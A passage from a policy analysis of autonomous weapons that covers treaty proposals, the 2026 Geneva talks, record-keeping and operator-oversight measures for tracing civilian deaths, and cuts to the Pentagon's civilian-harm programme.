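| Town, wide search | 2 | 50 | 4 | 1% | 4 |
| Town, narrow search | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Nearly empty desert, wide search | 0.02 | 50 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 |

Narrowing the search in the town cuts the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 400 without improving the software. The army would lose that benefit if it flew 400 narrow missions instead of one wide one, so the limit on scale matters too.

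The formula also assumes that the army wants to avoid civilian objects. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was heading for a single petrol station, so it would have met quite strict limits on area and duration.

"Human control" could mean that a person decides in advance what the weapon may attack and where, or that a person can stop the attack. The Russian operators had the first kind of control but not the second. Requiring the second would protect civilians better, but it would also rule out most drones that keep flying after a jammer cuts their link, and armies want those drones on a front line full of jammers. A compromise would be to let a drone operate without its link only over an area that someone has just checked for civilians, and to make it disarm itself outside that area.

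### The Red Cross proposal and its critics

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and over a limited area, and with a person able to intervene.

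The ban on targeting people rests partly on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands may no longer be attacked. A sensor may also misidentify a farmer with a shovel as a soldier. Tanks rarely raise these problems. But the ban would not protect people inside a civilian car if the target profile were "car", so the ICRC's restriction to military objects is just as important.

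Governments that oppose a new treaty, including the United States, argue that existing law already covers these weapons. Under that law, a petrol station that serves only civilians is an unlawful target whether a pilot or a program selects it. These governments also fear that a ban would prevent the use of weapons that could spare civilians, as Arkin hopes they will. "Unpredictable" is also hard to define, since nobody knows exactly where an artillery shell will land either. A treaty would have to state how much uncertainty is too much, and in what surroundings.

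They are right that existing law already prohibited attacking the station in Zaporizhzhia if it had no military use. But that law mostly covers how an attacker used a weapon. It gives engineers and buyers much less guidance about which target profiles to refuse, and the word "feasible" leaves commanders wide discretion over checks. A specific rule can stop a weapon at the design stage, before any dispute over what a commander knew.

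Some critics prefer risk-based rules, which become stricter as the danger to civilians rises. A gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea might need only ordinary testing, while a drone that hunts vehicles in a city would need tests in similar streets, a tight limit on where it can operate and a working link to its operator. Such rules could also cover decision-support systems, which talks on autonomous weapons leave out. They would let an army use an autonomous weapon that proved safer for civilians than the shells it replaced.

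Its weakness is that the army that wants the weapon would probably be the one assessing the risk. That army has reason to give its own soldiers' safety more weight than that of civilians who cannot question the result, and it can keep its test data secret. Independent assessors, or a rule that gives civilian and soldiers' lives equal weight, would make the approach much more convincing. States could also combine the two approaches by banning a few weapons outright and setting graded rules for the others.

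Applied to a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, these rules give different answers:

| Rule | Would it allow the drone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Probably | An army could send it to a military fuel depot far from homes |
| Limits on area and duration | Probably | It was flying to one petrol station |
| Only objects that are military by nature | No | Propane tanks are not military by nature |
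| Ban on targeting people | Yes | Its software was looking for tanks |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Probably not | It was experimental and flew into a building |
| A person able to intervene | No | It had no link to an operator |
| Risk-based rules | Not over a city, if the assessor is honest | It carried explosives past homes without adequate testing |

The restriction to military objects would have stopped this drone even if its navigation had worked perfectly, but the ban on targeting people, which gets much of the public attention, would not have.

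### The November conference

In October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. Fewer countries, nearly 100, wanted the Geneva conference in November to open negotiations on a legally binding ban on weapons that can kill without a final human order, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The United States and others opposed such a mandate.

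The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Experts have two years to draft an instrument, and governments will decide later whether it will be binding. Russia and the United States had both resisted binding rules.

In earlier rounds of the talks, Britain argued that existing law was enough. In 2022, France and Germany joined other European states in proposing to ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. Peru and other states called the same year for a new binding protocol to the convention.

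Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots considered it the lowest common denominator. The mandate is some progress, because governments had discussed these weapons for 13 years without agreeing to draft rules. But it does not yet limit any weapon, and the governments that resisted binding rules can still block them in two years.

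States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere and adopt it by a vote. The 163 that backed the resolution outnumber the convention's 128 members. Governments took a similar route in 1997, when they agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. The United States and Russia never joined the ban, and several of Russia's neighbours began to leave it in 2025 because they feared an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, since the states most exposed to attack have the strongest reason to want weapons that spare their soldiers.

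Russia would probably not have obeyed a treaty in Zaporizhzhia, given how its pilots treated civilians in Kherson under existing law. A treaty would matter more to armies that intend to follow the rules and need to know which weapons to buy. It could also make violations easier to prove. If states had banned target profiles for objects that are not military by nature, the code naming propane tanks would be evidence of a breach, and investigators would not have to prove what the operators intended.

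## Records, investigation and redress that would make a strike traceable

To trace a civilian's death to a decision, investigators need to obtain the weapon's target profile. They also need to know who approved the attack, what that person saw and what the army already knew about the weapon's errors. Someone has to record all this before anyone knows that the strike went wrong.

A hypothetical strike shows which records matter. An army sends an autonomous drone to search six square kilometres for trucks carrying rocket launchers. The drone sends its operator a picture of each target it finds and attacks after 20 seconds unless he stops it. It finds a truck carrying a water-well drilling rig, whose folded mast resembles a launcher. The operator does nothing, and the drone kills the three-person drilling crew.

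### From the test range to the families

| Stage | What to record | Who records it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review and testing | Conditions of approval, and errors for each type of object | Military lawyers and testers | Did anyone know that the drone confused such trucks with launchers? |
| Preparing the drone | Software version and target profile | The unit's technicians | Had the testers tested this version? |
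| Choosing the area | Source and date of the intelligence, with any objections | Intelligence analysts | Was there a current reason to search there? |
| Approval | Names of the commander and operator, what each saw and how long each took | The command software | Could they have noticed the mistake? |
| Attack | Camera images, the software's label, and any order to abort | The drone and its ground station | What did the drone detect, and could anyone still stop it? |
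| Damage assessment | What the drone hit, who died, and how the assessors know | A team outside the unit that fired | Does the army know that it killed civilians? |
| Investigation | Evidence, findings and any action taken | Investigators outside the chain of command | Which decision led to the deaths, and who must answer for it? |
| Payment | Amount, recipients and the explanation they received | A claims office | What did the families get, and has the same fault killed before? |

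In this case, the test report shows that the software mistook 12 of 80 drilling rigs and cranes for launchers. The lawyers therefore approved the drone on condition that nobody use it where such machines were working. But the commander's order does not include this condition. Investigators can ask who should have passed it on and whether the commander received it. Without the test report, the deaths would look like the fault of an operator who failed to press a button within 20 seconds.

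The test report is relevant only if the drone was running the software the testers examined. A version number cannot prove this, because someone could change the software without changing the number. The technicians should also store the software file's hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, which changes if anyone alters a single character.

Analysts should record both when evidence was collected and when it was entered, since the two dates may be years apart. They should put objections in the same file, because the person approving a strike may never see a warning in separate software, such as the analyst's note about Minab. The command software should also save a copy of the operator's screen, because the army may have held a sharp photograph of the drilling rig while the operator saw a small, blurred one.

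If a drone's last image shows a burning truck, the unit operating it could report a destroyed launcher. The team assessing strikes therefore needs a way for residents to report deaths, and it should compare their reports with the list of strikes.

The army could then make an ex gratia payment, which a state gives without admitting legal liability. The money can reach the families quickly but may leave them without an explanation, so accepting it should not end the investigation. The claims office should also link each payment to the weapon's software version. If the army has paid for five strikes by the same version, the officials who buy its weapons have good reason to withdraw that version.

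### Limits that a commander signs before launch

The commander in the example signed an order that left out the most important warning. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a fuller document called an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept in case they later cannot decide. A commander whose drone will be out of contact, or will act too fast for him to follow, can likewise make the important decisions beforehand.

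The commander would first run the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, who would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could judge them properly. The directive would then describe the weapon and its weak points, the terrain and weather it could operate in, and the missions the commander authorised. It would set out his legal obligations, his goals and the risks he accepted, along with procedures for safety and for recovering a damaged weapon. It would also separate what the manufacturer had designed from what the commander had authorised, and specify what the weapon must record for later review. Devitt suggests more senior commanders should understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using the weapon.

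The directive for the drone should have included the lawyers' condition. If the commander had signed the directive and still sent the drone to a district with drilling crews, he could not have said that nobody warned him. If his staff had left the condition out, they would have had to explain why. Devitt argues that a commander cannot bear moral responsibility if others gave him only the facts that suited their purposes.

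She also warns that in medicine, much evidence suggests advance care directives do little to improve the outcomes that matter, because it is very hard to plan for a patient's changing condition. She answers that an autonomous system can be limited to certain functions, and that it cannot change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. This is convincing for limits that software can check, such as a boundary or a time, but less so for recognising targets, because a drone can follow its instructions exactly and still mistake a drilling rig for a launcher. Commanders may also come to sign directives without reading them.

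*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software check these limits while the machine is operating. Each AI system would be registered to an identifiable person or organisation and carry legal terms that a computer can evaluate. The proposal also extends to military mission plans. Registration would make it easier to find who is responsible for a drone, but someone would still have to choose sensible terms.

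### How to tell whether an operator was checking

The record shows that the operator had 20 seconds, but not whether he used them to look at the truck. Investigators can learn more from his other decisions. If an independent review finds that 10% of the machine's proposed targets were wrong, and he rejected only 1% of all proposed targets, he approved at least nine in ten of the wrong ones. Without such a review, a low rejection rate proves little, because the machine may have been right.

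The time an operator spends on each decision is also hard to interpret without context. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in an empty field, but not to read an intelligence file. The software should therefore log which pictures and documents the operator opened. Otherwise, an operator who left the screen open for five minutes while doing something else would seem careful.

Planted test cases are harder to fake. A team outside the unit adds cases with known answers, such as a school or a drilling rig, and counts how many the operator stops. The software must block any real attack on them. Airport security services test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. The test needs many cases because, at the usual 95% confidence level, an operator who stops all 20 planted cases may still miss up to 14% of such cases in the long run. He would have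 to stop about 300 in a row to show that he misses fewer than 1%. If many operators miss the same cases, the screen or the time limit is probably at fault.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a single measure of how much a person contributes to the result. Let Y be the machine's label for an object, and Z the outcome, which is either an attack or no attack. The person's share is:

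Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If p(z) is the share of cases with outcome z, then:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z)

H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's label is known. The operator's share is 0 if he always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if his decisions have no connection with the label.

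Suppose that a machine labels 100 objects, and the operator makes these decisions:

| Machine's label | Attack | No attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target | 45 | 5 |
| Not a target | 5 | 45 |

Half of the cases end in an attack, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Under each label, the operator overrules the machine in 10% of cases, which leaves this much uncertainty:

H(Z|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

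His share is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 47%. If he overruled the machine only once in 50 cases under each label, his share would fall to 14%.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of an autonomous weapon in which the operator always had the final word. When the machine was more than twice as good as he was at telling targets from other objects, his share fell below 20%. The result was the same whether he had to approve each attack or could only stop it. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knew exactly how reliable the machine was, and they ignored time pressure, so these figures do not describe real crews. But they support the conclusion that a rule requiring "a human in the loop" can give that human very little influence.

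The measure shows how independently of the machine an operator decides, not how carefully. An operator who tossed a coin for each target would score 100%, while a sensible operator with an excellent machine would score close to zero. The measure also works only if the machine labels some cases as harmless. In the invented strike, the drone showed its operator only supposed launchers, so the machine's label, Y, never varied. The formula would have given 100% if he had stopped a few at random, and no answer if he had stopped none, because both entropies would have been zero. Planted drilling rigs would have tested his care much better.

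An army can use the measure before it buys a weapon. If the operator's expected share is low, the army should not count him as a safeguard or later blame him as if he had been one. Douer and Meyer find that people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks, so giving the operator a separate source of information, such as a second camera, may improve oversight more than requiring a second person to approve the strike.

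### What the United States built, then cut

In 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to adopt a policy on civilian casualties. In August 2022, after press investigations of failed strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan contains 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

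The plan added work before and after a strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper risk analysis before an attack. Some staff acted as a "red team" that challenged the reasons for a proposed strike, while others assessed reports of civilian deaths afterwards. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained officers and studied past mistakes. The Army was also building a data platform, due for first use on 1 October 2025, to store reports of harm in a standard format.

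By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) gives the total as just under 200 and the annual cost as around $80 million. By comparison, the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 was $1.5 trillion.

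In early 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the programme's staff, reduce it to a small office in Washington or end it. Nine chose the 65% cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Hegseth cut much further, and when the war with Iran began in February 2026, about two dozen people remained, some part-time. Central Command, which had said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff, had one.

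*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Army stopped paying for the data platform, while the centre developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant might sort reports faster, but it cannot supply evidence that no one has collected.

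The effect on investigations became clear in May 2026, when a senator asked Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Cooper said his command had not looked into them. The Intercept (2026) reports that he also said the United States had no means to corroborate such reports. The same day, the inspector general's report criticised the end of funding for the database. Five days later, Cooper said he and his team had spent the weekend on the strike reports and had linked only Minab to an American strike. A weekend may be long enough to compare 40 reports with a list of strikes, but not to interview witnesses or examine fragments from each site.

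It is harder to show that the cuts caused the Minab strike. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. A team mapping schools around Iranian bases might well have found the one in Minab. But the wrong label also went uncorrected during the programme's best-staffed years, and the plan relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency, the source of that label, to analyse civilian surroundings.

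The programme also had serious faults before Hegseth's cuts. The inspector general found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024. The Pentagon had made progress on all 11 of the plan's objectives by February 2025 but had not fully met any of them by the September deadline.

Federal law still requires the centre and a policy with uniform standards for recording, investigating and acknowledging civilian harm. The inspector general recommended a plan to comply, but the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, disagreed that one was necessary and pointed out that the centre still had full-time staff. In July, according to ProPublica, ten Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth that the cuts were a failure of leadership and potentially illegal. Congress had provided $11.6 million for 2026, though the Pentagon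 had earlier estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million. The Pentagon appears to have requested nothing for 2027.

Even so, Colby proposed in April 2026 to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff, who would handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Those tasks all come after a strike, but the commands could also use their new staff to check targets beforehand. In August, Defense One reported that a partial revival could come soon.

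### Programmes elsewhere

Other forces have built parts of such a system. In 2008, NATO's mission in Afghanistan set up a cell to track civilian casualties, and the African Union's mission in Somalia later did the same. Australia's controls on autonomous weapons, which Devitt uses as a case study, require an auditable trail of decisions from the weapon's design to its use.

Redress can be slow. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off an explosion that killed dozens of civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019. It then paid for local rebuilding projects instead of compensating each family. Such projects can help a whole town, but they don't address each bereaved family's loss.

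Western governments also compare their methods. The United States helped found a multinational group on protecting civilians but sent no delegation when the group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Secrecy, lost recorders and slower attacks

Armies have good reasons to keep some records secret, since an enemy could learn from a target profile how to disguise its launchers. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that secure records can help prove that people controlled an attack by an uncrewed vehicle. On the day of the strike, an army could seal the record and give an outside body only its hash, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. If the army later handed over an altered record, the hash would not match. Each record could also contain the hash of the one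 before, so that nobody could secretly remove a strike from the middle of the series. Inspectors with security clearance could open the records after an agreed delay, such as when the software is no longer in use.

A hash cannot prove that the original record was truthful, or that the army made one for every strike. Inspectors would need to compare the records with the number of drones missing from the army's stores. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, propose routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, store and use such systems. They think these inspections and other checks would make cheating on a ban too risky to be worthwhile. That may be too optimistic about a state at war, which could refuse to let inspectors in.

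An explosion may destroy the drone's recorder, but the test report, the target profile and the approval are stored elsewhere. Investigators would lose only what the drone recorded after its last transmission. A drone with a working link can send its pictures before impact. One without a link could store them in a hardened case, though this would add weight, or a second drone could film the attack. Ordinary computers also sometimes survive, as in the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia.

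An enemy may also capture a drone and its recordings. The drone can keep the recordings unreadable by encrypting them with a key that cannot decrypt them, while the army keeps the decryption key at home. The enemy could still study the drone's software, but that danger exists whether or not the drone carries a recorder.

Most of these records would not slow down an attack, because software can save the screen, the time and the target profile automatically. If officers also spent ten seconds typing a reason for each of 1,000 targets, that would add less than three hours of work, which 20 officers could finish in under nine minutes. A crew with two seconds to stop a missile has no time to type a reason, so it would have to rely on the automatic log. Reading an intelligence file takes time, but that delay comes from checking the target, which the law already requires where feasible. Central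 Command told Hegseth's staff that the civilian-harm programme had made its forces more precise and "more lethal".

### When a state investigates itself

Technology cannot force a government to open its records or act on them. The law already required the Pentagon to have a centre for protecting civilians, but the centre's staff could not investigate the deadliest known American mistake of the war.

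A government also decides whose deaths to count. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the figure leaves out everyone who died in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Better recorders would not change that figure unless the Pentagon also changed its counting rules.

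The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. States do accept outside supervision in some fields. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, explain that supervision matters to states because each fears that a rival who breaks an agreement will gain an advantage in war.

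A treaty could also discourage states from withholding records. If a state refused to show them to a claims commission, the commission could presume that the victims' account was correct. The families of the drilling crew could then win their claim without the test report, and the army would have a reason to produce any evidence in its favour. The commission could read the records in private to protect real secrets. Governments would still have to agree to this rule in advance, and the Pentagon's refusal to draw up a plan for complying with American law suggests that the United States would be unlikely to do so.
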